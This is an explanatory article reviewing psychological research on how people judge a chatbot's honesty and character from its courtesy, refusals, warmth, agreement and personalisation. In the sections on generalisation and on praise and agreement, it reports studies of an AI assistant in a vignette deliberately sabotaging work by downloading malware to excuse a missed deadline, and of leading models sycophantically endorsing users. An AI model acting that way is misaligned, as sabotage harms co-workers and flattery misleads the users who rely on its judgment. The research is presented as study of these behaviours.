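# How people judge an AI's moral character from its politeness and its refusals

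## What does it mean to credit an AI with good character?

People who use chatbots form opinions of the system as well as its answers, and may see it as honest or evasive, principled or easily swayed, well-meaning or indifferent. Psychologists call such opinions judgements of moral character when they are about a person, and researchers now apply the same ideas and questionnaires to artificial intelligence (AI). These judgements affect what people believe and do. Users base them on little evidence, because most of what they can observe is the chatbot's manner, such as how friendly it is, how it apologises and how it refuses requests.

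Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she has just started taking tablets for high blood pressure and gets dizzy when she stands up. The chatbot expresses sympathy, explains that these drugs often cause dizziness in the first weeks, suggests getting up slowly, and lists the symptoms she should see a doctor about. She then asks whether she could halve the dose. The chatbot apologises and declines, saying that it cannot advise her to change a prescription but that a pharmacist could talk it through with her today.

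From these two replies she might conclude that the chatbot knows some medicine, that its explanation of the dizziness is true, that it cares how she is, and that it has principles it will not bend to please her. She might also suppose that a system this careful would be careful with her private details, or that nobody could talk it into giving dangerous advice. The exchange supports some of these conclusions much better than others. She can check the explanation against the leaflet in the box, but the sympathy would read the same if the explanation were wrong. The refusal may reflect concern for her safety, but it is just as consistent with a rule the company wrote to limit its liability, or with a lack of information about her case.

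Exchanges like this are now ordinary. About half of US adults (49%) use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, according to Pew Research Center figures in TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 young people, 33% said they had an AI companion (Gault, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 2026).

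### Three grounds of trust

Much of the research takes its vocabulary from an account of trust between people at work. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable. The person who trusts relies on another party to do something important and expects them to do it, whether or not it is possible to watch or control them. In their model, this willingness depends on the truster's general readiness to trust anyone and on three perceptions of the other party.

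Competence, also called ability, is the perceived skill to do the task. It is specific to a domain, so a manager may trust an engineer with a technical analysis but not with a nervous client. Benevolence is the perceived wish to do good to the truster for reasons other than profit. An example is a mentor who helps a junior colleague without any duty or reward. Integrity is the perception that someone keeps to a set of principles the truster finds acceptable. Most observers would not credit integrity to someone who consistently pursues profit above all else, because they reject that principle.

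This last condition makes the judgment of a refusal depend on the observer's own values. The chatbot's refusal may look like integrity to the woman with the tablets if she thinks a drug company's dosing rules deserve respect. But if she thinks adults should decide such things for themselves, she may think less of the system for following the rule, even though she sees that it did so faithfully.

Mayer and colleagues stress that the three perceptions are related but can vary separately. A mentor who means well but doesn't understand the company can ruin a junior colleague's career. An able, honest mentor with no attachment to the colleague may pass on the colleague's admission of mistakes to the people whose knowing would hurt the colleague most. A chatbot could show similar gaps if it worded a wrong answer kindly, or gave a correct answer but was designed by its owner to sell something.

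Mayer and colleagues also proposed that integrity should matter most at the start of a relationship, when people can learn about someone's past conduct from others but have no evidence yet of that person's goodwill towards them. Benevolence should gain weight later. Chatbots may well upset this order, because sympathetic wording looks like goodwill from the first reply. The evidence that Mayer and colleagues list for integrity, such as consistent past actions, credible reports from others and a match between words and deeds, is hard to get within a single conversation.

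Their definition covers only parties whom the truster perceives as acting of their own will. It can therefore apply to a chatbot even if no one has settled whether the chatbot has a will, as long as users respond as though it did, and people tend to apply social rules to machines. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, point to recent work on trust in AI in general and in 20 specific systems. Perceived performance, ethicality and sincerity all predicted how far people trusted the systems. Users seem to consider whether an AI is good as well as whether it works.

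### Why psychologists separate morality from warmth

For a long time the standard theory held that people judge each other on two dimensions, warmth and competence. Researchers counted sincerity and trustworthiness as part of warmth, along with friendliness and sociability. Goodwin (2015), in the review *Moral Character in Person Perception*, objected that this treats moral character and sociability as the same thing. For example, the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein was highly principled and notoriously severe with his students. L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, was in Goodwin's view charming and of dubious character.

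The main evidence comes from Goodwin, Piazza and Rozin (2014), in *Moral character information predominates in person perception and evaluation*. To identify which traits were moral, they had groups of participants rate how useful each of 170 traits would be for judging a person's moral character, warmth or abilities. On a scale from 1 to 9, a set of traits that included honest, fair and principled averaged 7.64 for judging morality and 5.50 for judging warmth. A set that included sociable, easygoing and funny averaged 5.15 for morality and 7.32 for warmth. A set that included kind, empathetic and helpful scored above 7 on both.

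These averages explain much of why a pleasant chatbot might pass for a good one. Participants treated friendliness as some evidence of morality. The 5.15 average is near the middle of the scale and well above the 3.94 they gave to ability traits such as intelligent and creative. The traits that count toward both friendliness and morality are also the ones a chatbot's wording displays most easily. Expressions of sympathy and offers of further help come across as empathy and helpfulness, which people take as signs of character. Honesty is harder to display, because a false sentence can sound exactly like a true one.

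Goodwin and colleagues then tested which kind of trait shapes the overall impression more. When participants judged people from their own lives, purely moral traits explained almost eight times as much of the variation in overall impressions as purely warm ones. In two experiments, the researchers varied the traits of imaginary people in 12 roles, from surgeon to store cashier. Moral traits had more influence than warm traits in nine of the roles and equal influence in the other three. The gap was smaller when readers formed impressions of strangers from 235 *New York Times* obituaries. Moral information explained a little over two and a half times as much of the variation as information about warmth, though warmth still contributed independently.

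So character matters a great deal once people think they know it, but these experiments didn't test whether people can detect it. Participants either judged people they already knew or read descriptions that stated the traits. None of them had to judge a stranger's honesty from a few polite sentences, as someone typing to a chatbot does.

### How researchers measure the judgement

Most studies use rating scales. In questionnaires that follow the three-part model, people rate integrity by indicating how far they agree, for example, that the other party has a strong sense of justice, can be relied on to keep its word, and acts on sound principles. Separate items measure trust itself, such as whether the respondent would hand over a critical task without being able to check on it.

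The psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman built a scale for robots out of single words, and HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024) lists all sixteen. Eight concern performance, including "reliable", "consistent", "skilled" and "competent". The other eight concern moral trust and fall into two groups: "sincere", "genuine", "candid" and "authentic", and "ethical", "respectable", "principled" and "has integrity". No group covers benevolence, so a researcher who uses this version can report a rise in moral trust without having asked whether people think the robot cares about them.

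In *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust*, Ullman and Malle tested whether people keep the four groups apart or just give a robot they approve of high marks on all of them. The study had 798 participants and 32 conditions, each combining one of four scenarios with a change in the robot's behaviour, for better or worse, aimed at one of the four kinds of trust. They present the results as evidence that people can distinguish the components. Judgments of one component probably still affect judgments of another. Myers and Everett cite research in which people judged those who had acted immorally to be less competent, even though they said moral character should have no bearing on job performance.

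In 2019, the communication researcher Jaime Banks measured whether people regard a machine as a moral agent at all. HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Moral Agency Scale (PMA)* (2024) describes ten items on two dimensions, morality and dependency. Dependency is the degree to which the machine merely follows its programming or other human control, and a high score on it counts against agency. Someone could easily rate a chatbot as honest on Malle and Ullman's scale and also agree, on Banks's, that it only does what its makers programmed it to do. Crediting a machine with character also doesn't require believing that it has feelings. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 participants rated 26 AI and non-AI entities, and they put ChatGPT level with a rock in its capacity for pleasure and pain.

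Banks defined the attribution as "independent of whether it actually has agency or morality", which leaves open whether an AI can really be a moral agent. Sullins (2006) argues in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?* that a robot can be one without being a person if it is significantly autonomous, its behaviour makes sense only when one ascribes good or bad intentions to it, and it shows an understanding of its responsibility to others. Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, likewise thinks that robots may someday act from ethical principles and not merely in accordance with them. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* argues that existing machines are not full ethical agents, because such an agent must be able to account for its choices and the only known examples are adult humans of sound mind.

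### Liking, believing, crediting with integrity, relying

When a researcher reports that some feature of a chatbot increases trust, the measurement behind the report may be any of four things.

| Outcome | What the person does | How a study can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | Finds the system pleasant | Ratings of friendliness, or of the wish to use it again |
| Believing | Accepts a particular statement as true | Questions about whether the statement is correct |
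| Crediting with integrity | Judges the system honest and principled | Ratings on words such as "sincere" and "principled" |
| Relying | Acts on the system's output | A record of whether people follow its advice or change their own answer |

Liking a chatbot, believing it, relying on it and crediting it with good character often go together, but they need not. The woman with the tablets may like the chatbot and think it honest, yet still call her doctor before doing anything, because an honest source can be mistaken. Her brother may find the sympathy cloying and attribute the refusal to the company's lawyers. If he takes the same tablets and starts getting up slowly on the chatbot's advice, he has believed it and relied on it without liking it or crediting it with good character.

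Mayer and colleagues similarly distinguish trust, which is a willingness to take a risk, from the act of taking it. They point out that people cooperate with those they do not trust when they see little risk or have no alternative. A Pew Research Center survey finding may be an example. Haner (2026) reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they encounter inaccurate information there at least sometimes. These people use chatbots for news despite doubting them, though some presumably check what they read against other sources and so rely on chatbots less than their use suggests.

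Survey questions can also fail to fit a single category. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports on a Pew survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, in which nearly all of those who use chatbots for health found the information helpful. "Helpful" might mean that the answer was clear, comforting, or seemed true, or that the person acted on it and felt better. The figure doesn't prove any one of these, just as an experiment on liking doesn't prove that people will follow bad advice.

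### Where a chatbot's manner comes from

A person's manners come from upbringing and temperament, and observers may learn something about the person from them. A chatbot acquires its manner in four steps, and different people may control different steps.

Developers first train a large language model, the program underlying the chatbot, to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing that includes both condolence letters and forum insults. At this stage the model can continue a text in almost any tone and has no settled manner of its own.

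The developer then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on chosen examples. These are typically conversations in which an assistant answers questions in the style the developer wants, and they can include examples of how to decline. In preference training, human raters or another AI system then compare alternative answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. Raters respond to the whole answer, including its tone, so if they favour considerate wording, the model will produce more of it, even where the content is no better.

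In the last step, the operator, the business that builds a product on the model, writes instructions that the model receives with each conversation. The user usually does not see these instructions, which can give the model a name, a cheerful personality and a list of subjects to decline. They do not change the trained model, so two products can run on the same model and have very different manners.

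The refusal to discuss halving a dose could originate in any of the last three steps, and the woman could not tell which from its wording. Manner is still some evidence of character, because the training that produces courteous refusals can also change how a model behaves in more important ways. Myers and Everett note that more capable models now tend to agree better with human moral intuitions. They attribute this largely to deliberate safety work, including preference training with human raters, "constitutional" training against written principles, and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Equally capable models that never had such training, or that someone has fine-tuned to remove it, do not show the same agreement. An operator could still use a few lines of instructions to make one of those models speak gently and refuse apologetically.

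## Why do people infer character from manners?

People judge one another's character from small acts, often within minutes of meeting. The habit has some basis, because considerate behaviour and good character sometimes go together. Whether it also works on chatbots depends on what makes an act good evidence of character.

### What an act reveals about a person

Moral psychologists have mostly studied how people decide whether an act is right or wrong. Uhlmann, Pizarro and Diermeier (2015), in *A Person-Centered Approach to Moral Judgment*, argue that observers are often judging whether the person who did it is good or bad. On this view an act matters largely as evidence of lasting traits, so a fairly harmless act can badly damage someone's reputation. In one experiment they describe, participants thought it more immoral for a man to beat up his girlfriend than to beat up her cat, but judged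 the man who attacked the cat to be more coldhearted and sadistic. In another, participants in a hypothetical hiring task preferred to pay one candidate an extra $1 million in salary rather than hire another who had asked for a $40,000 marble table. They took the request as a sign of poor integrity. Landy and Uhlmann (2018), in *Morality is Personal*, describe the results behind the person-centred view as highly replicable.

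According to Uhlmann and colleagues, observers learn more about a person's character from bad acts than from good ones, because people often have ulterior motives for behaving well, such as wanting to make a good impression. Observers also give more weight to acts that are rare or extreme, or that have only one plausible motive. They learn more from a decision when someone makes it quickly, shows genuine emotion or gives something up to make it.

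Courtesy is weak evidence of character by most of these criteria. It is common and usually takes little effort, and a kind neighbour, a salesman and a swindler all have reasons to be polite. An observer should learn more from rudeness. A refusal may look like better evidence than courtesy because it risks annoying someone. People also tend to trust those who refuse to sacrifice one person to save several.

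The theory of costly signals explains why cost matters. In *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*, Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) model a game in which a Signaller decides whether to bear a cost to punish a stranger's selfishness, and a Chooser then decides whether to take the Signaller as a partner. Some Signallers do best by cooperating when trusted and others by cheating, but the Chooser cannot see which kind they are. The cost of punishing varies, and a Signaller gains from punishing only if that cost is less than the benefit of being chosen. The model's key assumption is that the cost is low more often for trustworthy Signallers.

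If Signallers punish only when it is cheap, a Chooser gains on average from accepting those who punish when

(chance that punishing is cheap for a trustworthy Signaller) / (chance that it is cheap for an exploitative one) > c / b

Here b is the probability that a Signaller is trustworthy multiplied by what the Chooser gains from such a partner, and c is the probability that a Signaller is exploitative multiplied by the loss. If c is twice b, trustworthy Signallers must punish more than twice as often as exploitative ones before Choosers benefit from trusting those who punish. A second condition ensures that Choosers do better to turn away those who don't punish. So the Chooser learns nothing from an act, however much the Signaller gives up to perform it, if both kinds of Signaller are equally likely to find it worthwhile.

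Jordan and colleagues tested the model with online participants playing for money. Choosers could send money to a Signaller, the experimenters tripled it, and the Signaller decided how much to return. Choosers sent 16 percentage points more to Signallers who had earlier paid to punish selfishness, and these Signallers returned 8 points more. Helping was a much stronger signal. When Signallers had instead had the chance to share money with someone, Choosers sent 39 points more to those who did, and the helpers returned 25 points more. When Signallers had been able to do both, Choosers relied less on punishment, sending punishers only 4 points more, and punishing no longer predicted how much a Signaller would return. A person talking to a chatbot rarely sees it do anything comparable to giving up money to help someone.

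### The same courtesy from a person and from a chatbot

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how often inferring honesty from courtesy can be wrong. Suppose honest people are courteous 80% of the time and dishonest people 40% of the time, and an observer initially thinks a stranger has a 50% chance of being honest. Among 100 honest and 100 dishonest strangers, 80 honest and 40 dishonest ones will be courteous. A courteous stranger therefore has an 80 in 120 chance of being honest, so the observer's estimate should rise to 67%.

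Now suppose that developers train chatbots to be courteous whether or not they are reliable, so that reliable systems are courteous 98% of the time and unreliable ones 97%. If half of all systems are reliable, the probability that a courteous one is reliable is 98 / (98 + 97), or 50.3%, which is almost the same as the 50% for all systems. Someone who applies the percentages for people to the chatbot will still put the probability at 67%.

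A longer conversation can make the error worse. If the user treats five polite replies as independent evidence, their belief that the system is reliable rises to 97% using the percentages for people, but only to 51% using those for chatbots. Treating the replies as independent would be a mistake even with a person, because someone who is polite once is likely to be polite again for the same reasons. Rudeness would be somewhat more informative, but users would hardly ever see it. In the example, 2% of reliable systems' replies and 3% of unreliable systems' replies are rude, so one rude reply should lower the belief to 40%.

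The example depends on the ratio between the two percentages, which nobody can work out from a conversation. In the example, the ratio is close to one because developers can train a chatbot's manner separately from its accuracy. If training for warmth also made chatbots less accurate, the ratio would fall below one, and courtesy would be slight evidence against a chatbot's accuracy.

### Why the habit carries over to machines

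Most users know they are talking to a machine, yet they respond to it as they do to a person. Researchers have offered three main explanations.

Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, review experiments in which people applied gender stereotypes to computers and treated them with politeness and reciprocity. They conclude that people do this mindlessly, out of habits triggered by social cues, without considering whether it makes sense. They reject the idea that people believe the computer is human or respond socially on purpose. Their theory, known as "Computers Are Social Actors", implies that a chatbot's apology affects users much as a person's would, even users who would deny being affected.

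The second explanation is based on people's beliefs about machines. The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar uses the term "machine heuristic" for the rule of thumb that machines are more secure and trustworthy than humans. According to Penn State's report on this research, people may think that machines don't gossip and have no designs on their private information. A user could then credit a chatbot with integrity simply because it is a machine. *Machine heuristic* (2024), which presents a scale for measuring the heuristic, lists both favorable and unfavorable labels that people attach to machines, including "expert", "fair", "rigid" and "superfluous".

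The third explanation is that users are knowingly playing along. In *Talkative AI and the fiction of artificial minds* (2026), summarised in Neuroscience News' *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt*, the philosopher Tom Roberts argues that people often imagine a chatbot to be an agent with thoughts and experiences, much as they do with characters in novels and films, except that the chatbot replies. Krueger and Roberts defended a similar view in *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions* (2024), and Clark and Fischer made a related case about robots in *Social robots as depictions of social agents* (2022). On this view, someone who calls a chatbot kind would be speaking like a reader who calls a fictional doctor kind.

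People can know that the speaker is imaginary and still be misled by what it tells them. Chatbots talk about real politics and real medicine, and Roberts warns that a likeable character may persuade users of falsehoods. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, also treats the exchange as make-believe, but argues that people can still learn about the world from it. So the woman with the blood pressure tablets might be pretending about who is speaking while sincerely believing what the chatbot told her about dizziness. *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* (2025) also objects that calling the exchange fiction does not resolve worries about emotional dependency or exploitation.

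The explanations lead to different expectations, although their proponents do not spell out all of these:

| Explanation | Who should respond socially | What familiarity should do | What knowing it is a machine should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic response | Everyone, including people who deny it | Nothing | Very little, since the cues are enough |
| Beliefs about machines | People who hold the relevant belief | Change the response only if it changes the belief | A lot, in the direction of the belief |
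| Make-believe | People willing to play along | Depend on whether playing along stays rewarding | Leave the warmth but remove most of the moral concern |

Evidence on familiarity counts against the automatic explanation. The best-known experiment supporting that explanation, from 1994, was based on the etiquette of giving kinder reviews to someone's face. A computer taught participants some facts, tested them and praised its own teaching. Participants then rated its performance, either on the same computer or on an identical one in another room. With ten people per condition, the average rating was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other one, as if people were being polite to the computer that had taught them. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 participants and found an average rating of 5.7 in both conditions.

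Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) reported in *Are People Polite to Computers?* that people are polite to computers. Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) looked for the same effect with robots in *Is the Social Desirability Effect in Human–Robot Interaction overestimated?*, but their data did not support it either.

Heyselaar suggests that the original effect came from novelty. In the early 1990s a computer that commented on its own performance was unusual, and students today have grown up with far more sociable machines. If so, the strong version of the theory is wrong, because its proponents held that experience makes no difference. Another possible reason for the null result is that participants assumed the two computers shared data over a network, and so were polite on both.

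A chatbot's manners may still affect people despite this result. The desktop computer in the experiment called itself "this computer" and never used language that suggested feelings, whereas a chatbot says "I" and expresses sympathy. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out that the early experiments typically used single sessions with computers that followed fixed rules, unlike today's personalised chatbots. Gambino, Fox and Ratan, in *Building a Stronger CASA*, think the theory needs expanding because people, technologies and the ways people use them have changed.

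The experiment also measured how politely people treat a computer, which is different from what they conclude when a computer is polite to them. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) reports that users still judge polite systems to be more trustworthy. But the effects may be shrinking. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* only partly replicated an earlier study of chatbots that use a conversational, human style, and found generally smaller effects.

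Beliefs about the speaker also matter. In *Machine Heuristic* (2019), Sundar and Jinyoung Kim had 160 people make airline reservations. Those who already believed in the superiority of machines were more willing to give their credit card details to a machine agent than to a human one. For the others, Sundar told Penn State, the type of agent made no difference. A reflex that everyone shares would not produce that pattern. The study measured reliance, so it doesn't show whether people thought the machine was principled.

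A machine label seems to have the opposite effect in emotional conversation. Kleinert et al. (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that AI created more closeness than humans did, but only when it was labelled as human. If cues in the wording were enough, the label should have mattered much less. A defender of the automatic explanation could reply that a label is itself a social cue, but the theory would then predict much less. Closeness is also different from a judgement of integrity, so the result is only indirect evidence about honesty.

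Make-believe is the hardest of the three explanations to test. Roberts observes that people have few qualms about wiping a chatbot's memory or switching it off, which fits the earlier survey in which participants gave ChatGPT no more capacity for pleasure and pain than a rock. But the automatic explanation also allows for people who deny that the machine has feelings and still respond to it socially. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, quoted by Heyselaar, remark that consciously treating an object as human takes effort and tends to stop when people are tired or distracted. This might suggest a better test. If courtesy increased trust in a chatbot as much among distracted users as among attentive ones, deliberate pretence would explain that trust poorly. Some users may not be pretending at all. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) describes "a striking increase" in how readily people attribute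 minds to AI systems.

The three explanations are compatible, and one person may well respond in all three ways during a single conversation. The evidence favours a weaker version of the automatic explanation, in which social cues influence people but their beliefs about the source can strengthen or cancel the effect. Make-believe seems most plausible for companion chatbots, where the user has chosen a character to talk to. It explains less well why someone would trust a dosage warning.

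### From one chatbot to all of them

People who have judged one chatbot may extend that judgement to others. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) tested this in two experiments, using a short story about an assistant in an office with an important deadline. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software so that the damage would excuse its late work, and its co-workers suffered as a result. In the other, it followed procedure and downloaded ordinary software. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant and others of its kind were to do various immoral and moral things. They also rated how much moral concern each deserved.

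The first experiment had 720 participants, and the assistant was either an unnamed chatbot or an unnamed human. Reading about the sabotage raised participants' rating of chatbot assistants' general tendency to act immorally from 2.74 to 3.93. It raised the same rating for human personal assistants from 2.67 to 3.49, and the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. Participants also became less inclined to expect moral behaviour from the group as a whole or to think that it deserved moral concern.

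In the second experiment, the assistant was named Ezal, and 684 participants rated "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general". The sabotage still raised the rating of AIs' tendency to act immorally, from 2.51 to 3.61, but the rating for humans hardly changed, from 4.05 to 4.15. The name alone can't be assumed to explain why the rating for humans stayed steady, because the researchers had also widened the groups from assistants to all AIs and all humans, and had asked every participant about both groups.

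Manoli and colleagues call the result a double standard and say that people judged AIs more harshly. The sabotage did worsen participants' opinion of AIs in general more than their opinion of humans in general, but they still thought AIs less likely to act immorally. People may have had a fairly good opinion of AI that changed easily, and a worse but firmly held opinion of humanity. The researchers suggest that people see AIs as all much alike, as they often do with groups they don't belong to, but did not test this.

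The results of the second experiment don't fit the simplest version of the automatic explanation well. If people simply applied their habits for judging humans, the damage should have spread in the same way in both cases. The results are better explained by a belief about what machines are like as a class. This is weak evidence, since the participants read a story and never talked to a chatbot. The researchers also excluded about 18% of recruits in each experiment, many of whom had misidentified whether the assistant was an AI or a human.

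Sabotage by one product would be a good reason to worry about another that runs on the same model, but a much weaker reason to worry about a different developer's system. The experiments compared sabotage only with ordinary work, so they did not test whether a courteous or principled chatbot improves people's opinion of AI in general. Uhlmann and colleagues argue that good acts are weaker evidence of character than bad ones. If they are right, any such improvement should be smaller than the damage from sabotage.

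## Does a warm tone or a persona make an AI seem more honest?

Friendly or personal wording often makes a chatbot seem kinder or more human, but on its own it has little effect on ratings of integrity. Researchers test this by giving people chatbots that differ in manner but are as similar as possible in substance. Agreeing with the user affects integrity ratings more than friendly wording does. If the chatbot had told the woman with the blood pressure tablets the same things in a brisk, impersonal style, she might have thought it less caring, but not necessarily less honest.

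### Polite and warm wording

Designers of polite chatbots often start from a theory that Brown and Levinson developed for conversations between people. In this theory, everyone has "face", a wish for approval (positive face) and a wish for freedom to act (negative face). A request can threaten both, because it takes up someone's time and may touch on something embarrassing. Speakers can soften the request with friendliness and interest, which appeal to positive face, or with apologies and hedging, which respect negative face.

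Bowman, Cooney and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring How Politeness Impacts the User Experience of Chatbots*, compared two kinds of politeness with plain speech. They built three chatbots that asked for the same information about a person's mood, sleep and day. The Direct chatbot told users to rate their mood from 1 to 5. The Passive one apologised for bothering them and asked whether they would mind. The Personal one said it was great to see them and that it would love to know their mood. Thirty-nine adults aged 18 to 35, most of them in university education, used all three chatbots for invented situations, such as a relaxed day after a busy week. They rated on seven-point scales how much they liked and trusted each chatbot and how much it seemed to care. Interviews followed.

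Many participants found the Personal chatbot caring and encouraging, but its friendliness made some of them distrust it. They found the Passive chatbot too apologetic, and some felt that it talked down to them. It ended by remarking that the task "wasn't too hard was it". The study is mostly about liking and perceived benevolence, and its single question about trust doesn't separate honesty from skill. The distrust is still informative because a chatbot that says it is curious about how someone slept is making a claim about itself that many users will not believe.

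Bowman and colleagues review earlier experiments with robots and voice assistants, which also had mixed results. In one, people liked a robot more and found it more considerate when it hedged its advice to a novice making cupcakes. A polite driving assistant improved the experience of a simulated drive when everything went normally, but made it worse when something failed.

Good manners may therefore suit some situations better than others. *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao varied how much was at stake. They recruited 447 people, mostly young and urban, from a Chinese survey platform. Each person chatted with one of two chatbots about stress for 20 turns, which took about six minutes. The warm chatbot used caring language and emojis, and the competent one was formal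 and efficient.

Participants then read a moral dilemma about either life and death or some lesser harm. The chatbot gave a scripted opinion that either accepted a smaller harm to prevent a larger one or refused to cause harm at all. Participants rated the chatbot's capacity for moral choices and for moral emotions such as concern, as well as its trustworthiness (competence, benevolence and integrity).

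Warmth alone did little to make the chatbot seem more capable of moral emotion, and formality alone did little to make it seem more capable of moral choice. When the stakes were low, participants tended to see the warm chatbot as more capable of moral emotion and more trustworthy. When lives were at stake, they saw the competent one as having more moral agency and emotion, especially if it recommended the trade-off. Dolan reports the direction of these differences but not their size. Because "trustworthy" here covers goodwill and skill as well as integrity, the low-stakes result doesn't show that warmth made the chatbot seem honest.

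The participants also attributed slightly more moral emotion to the chatbot when it accepted harm to one person to save more people. This seems surprising, because people tend to trust those who refuse such trade-offs. Zhang suggests that participants took the recommendation as concern for saving as many lives as possible. Judging whether someone cares is also different from judging whether to trust them, since someone can seem to care a great deal and still not seem safe to trust.

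A formal style might improve moral impressions by making the chatbot seem clever. Across nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants in total, Myers and Everett found that people expected an AI to be more moral when the researchers described it as more intelligent. The same inference may have improved moral impressions of Zhang and Zhao's competent chatbot. If so, a professional tone is no better as evidence of character than a kind one.

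*Tell Me Why, When, and How* (Mathur, Rahman and Desai, 2026) showed 140 older adults an interactive storyboard in which a voice assistant called Robin gave a man reminders or emergency alerts and explained why. Participants rated an agreeable Robin more favourably than a disagreeable one, whether it cited earlier conversations or current readings from the home. In emergencies, however, explanations based on current readings were especially helpful. These favourable ratings are closest to a measure of liking. The comparison was also with a disagreeable assistant, and unfriendliness may lose approval more easily than extra warmth gains it.

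### Praise and agreement

Politeness can become sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them at the expense of accuracy. A sycophantic chatbot may change the wording of its answer to praise the user, change the substance to match the user's opinion, or do both. Sun and Wang (2026) separated these two behaviors in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*.

Researchers had 224 US adults discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot for about six minutes. The chatbot opened with a balanced overview and asked for the participant's opinion. In half the conversations it then argued only for the participant's side, and in the other half it kept presenting both advantages and risks. The researchers also made its tone either complimentary, with phrases such as "That's an excellent point!", or neutral and professional.

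The measure closest to honesty was perceived authenticity. Participants said how far the responses felt artificial, how insincere they seemed, and whether the chatbot was pretending in order to please. Sun and Wang reversed these scores, so that a higher number on the scale from 1 to 7 means more authentic:

| Tone | Kept presenting both sides | Adopted the participant's view |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 4.03 | 3.55 |
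| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |

Agreement made a neutral chatbot seem more sincere and a complimentary one seem less sincere. The effect is small, accounting for about 2% of the variation in the ratings (partial eta squared of 0.02). Each average has a standard error of about 0.2, so the evidence that the effect of agreement depended on tone is stronger than the evidence for either difference alone.

Sun and Wang also say that the combination of compliments and agreement lowered trust. Their evidence is a statistical model in which the chatbot's behaviour affects how authentic people think it is, and perceived authenticity goes along with trust. They measured authenticity and trust after the conversation, so people who already trusted the chatbot may have rated it as more authentic for that reason. Participants also barely noticed the difference in tone, rating the complimentary chatbot 4.97 for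 being complimentary, warm and polite, and the supposedly neutral one 4.81.

Participants' comments suggest that compliments may have exposed a motive that people missed when the chatbot only agreed with them. Twenty-six participants who used the chatbot that both praised and agreed with them were sceptical of it, and one compared it to a "yes man". Another participant, whose neutral chatbot had come round to his view, thought it agreed because he was making good points, not because someone had programmed it to.

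Participants who used the neutral, agreeing chatbot were also the most likely to keep or strengthen their original view (73%, compared with 57% for the neutral chatbot that stayed balanced). This is a measure of belief, but it comes from an exploratory analysis, and attitudes to self-driving cars did not change significantly overall.

People preferred agreement more consistently when the subject was personal advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, on average. They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 US participants in total. In two, participants imagined being someone whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's actions. In the third,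 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat.

This research measured integrity directly. It used Malle and Ullman's robot trust scale, which separates moral trust from trust in performance. Moral trust was 6 to 9% higher when the AI took the participant's side. In the live chat, the difference was 0.45 points on a seven-point scale. Trust in performance was also 6 to 8% higher, and participants were 13% more likely to say they would return with similar questions. Some described the agreeing models as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

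Participants gave the critical chatbot lower marks for integrity. On Uhlmann and colleagues' account, its criticism should have been better evidence of character than agreement, because an adviser who tells someone they behaved badly has no obvious ulterior motive. Participants may have judged the chatbot by whether it agreed with them, since people who believe they were in the right will think an adviser who agrees is fair. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Their results therefore can't show how much of the difference in trust came from agreement raising it and how much from criticism lowering it.

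One of the experiments, with 804 participants, also varied the style of the reply. Some participants read a warm, informal, human-like version and others a neutral, machine-like one. Style by itself had no significant effect on moral trust or any other measure, but agreement raised moral trust by 0.57 points less in warm replies than in neutral ones. The estimated effect of agreement was 0.61 points, which appears to be the figure for neutral replies, so in warm replies agreement would have added almost nothing. The confidence interval for the 0.57 difference reaches almost to zero, which makes it weak evidence on its own, but Sun and Wang found the same pattern with a different topic and a different measure. Agreement seems to be more convincing when the tone is neutral.

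Endorsement affected participants' beliefs more than their trust. Those who received it rated themselves 25% more in the right in the live chat, and 43% and 62% more in the imagined conflicts. They were also 10 to 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Neither the reply's warmth nor a label saying who wrote it significantly changed these effects.

In an experiment with 801 participants, the same AI-written replies scored 1.09 points higher for moral trust when the researchers attributed them to a human rather than an AI, a larger difference than endorsement made. People who thought they were reading an AI rated its integrity lower but were influenced just as much. Warning people that a reply comes from a machine may therefore lower their ratings without reducing its influence on them.

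### Personalisation

A chatbot can also seem considerate by remembering the user. Lalot and Bertram, psychologists at the University of Basel, studied how this affects all three grounds of trust. Kern (2025) explains in *Conversing with chatbots* that their participants saw sample exchanges with an invented chatbot called Conversea and imagined using it themselves. A personalised version addressed the user by name and referred to previous conversations, while an impersonal version did neither.

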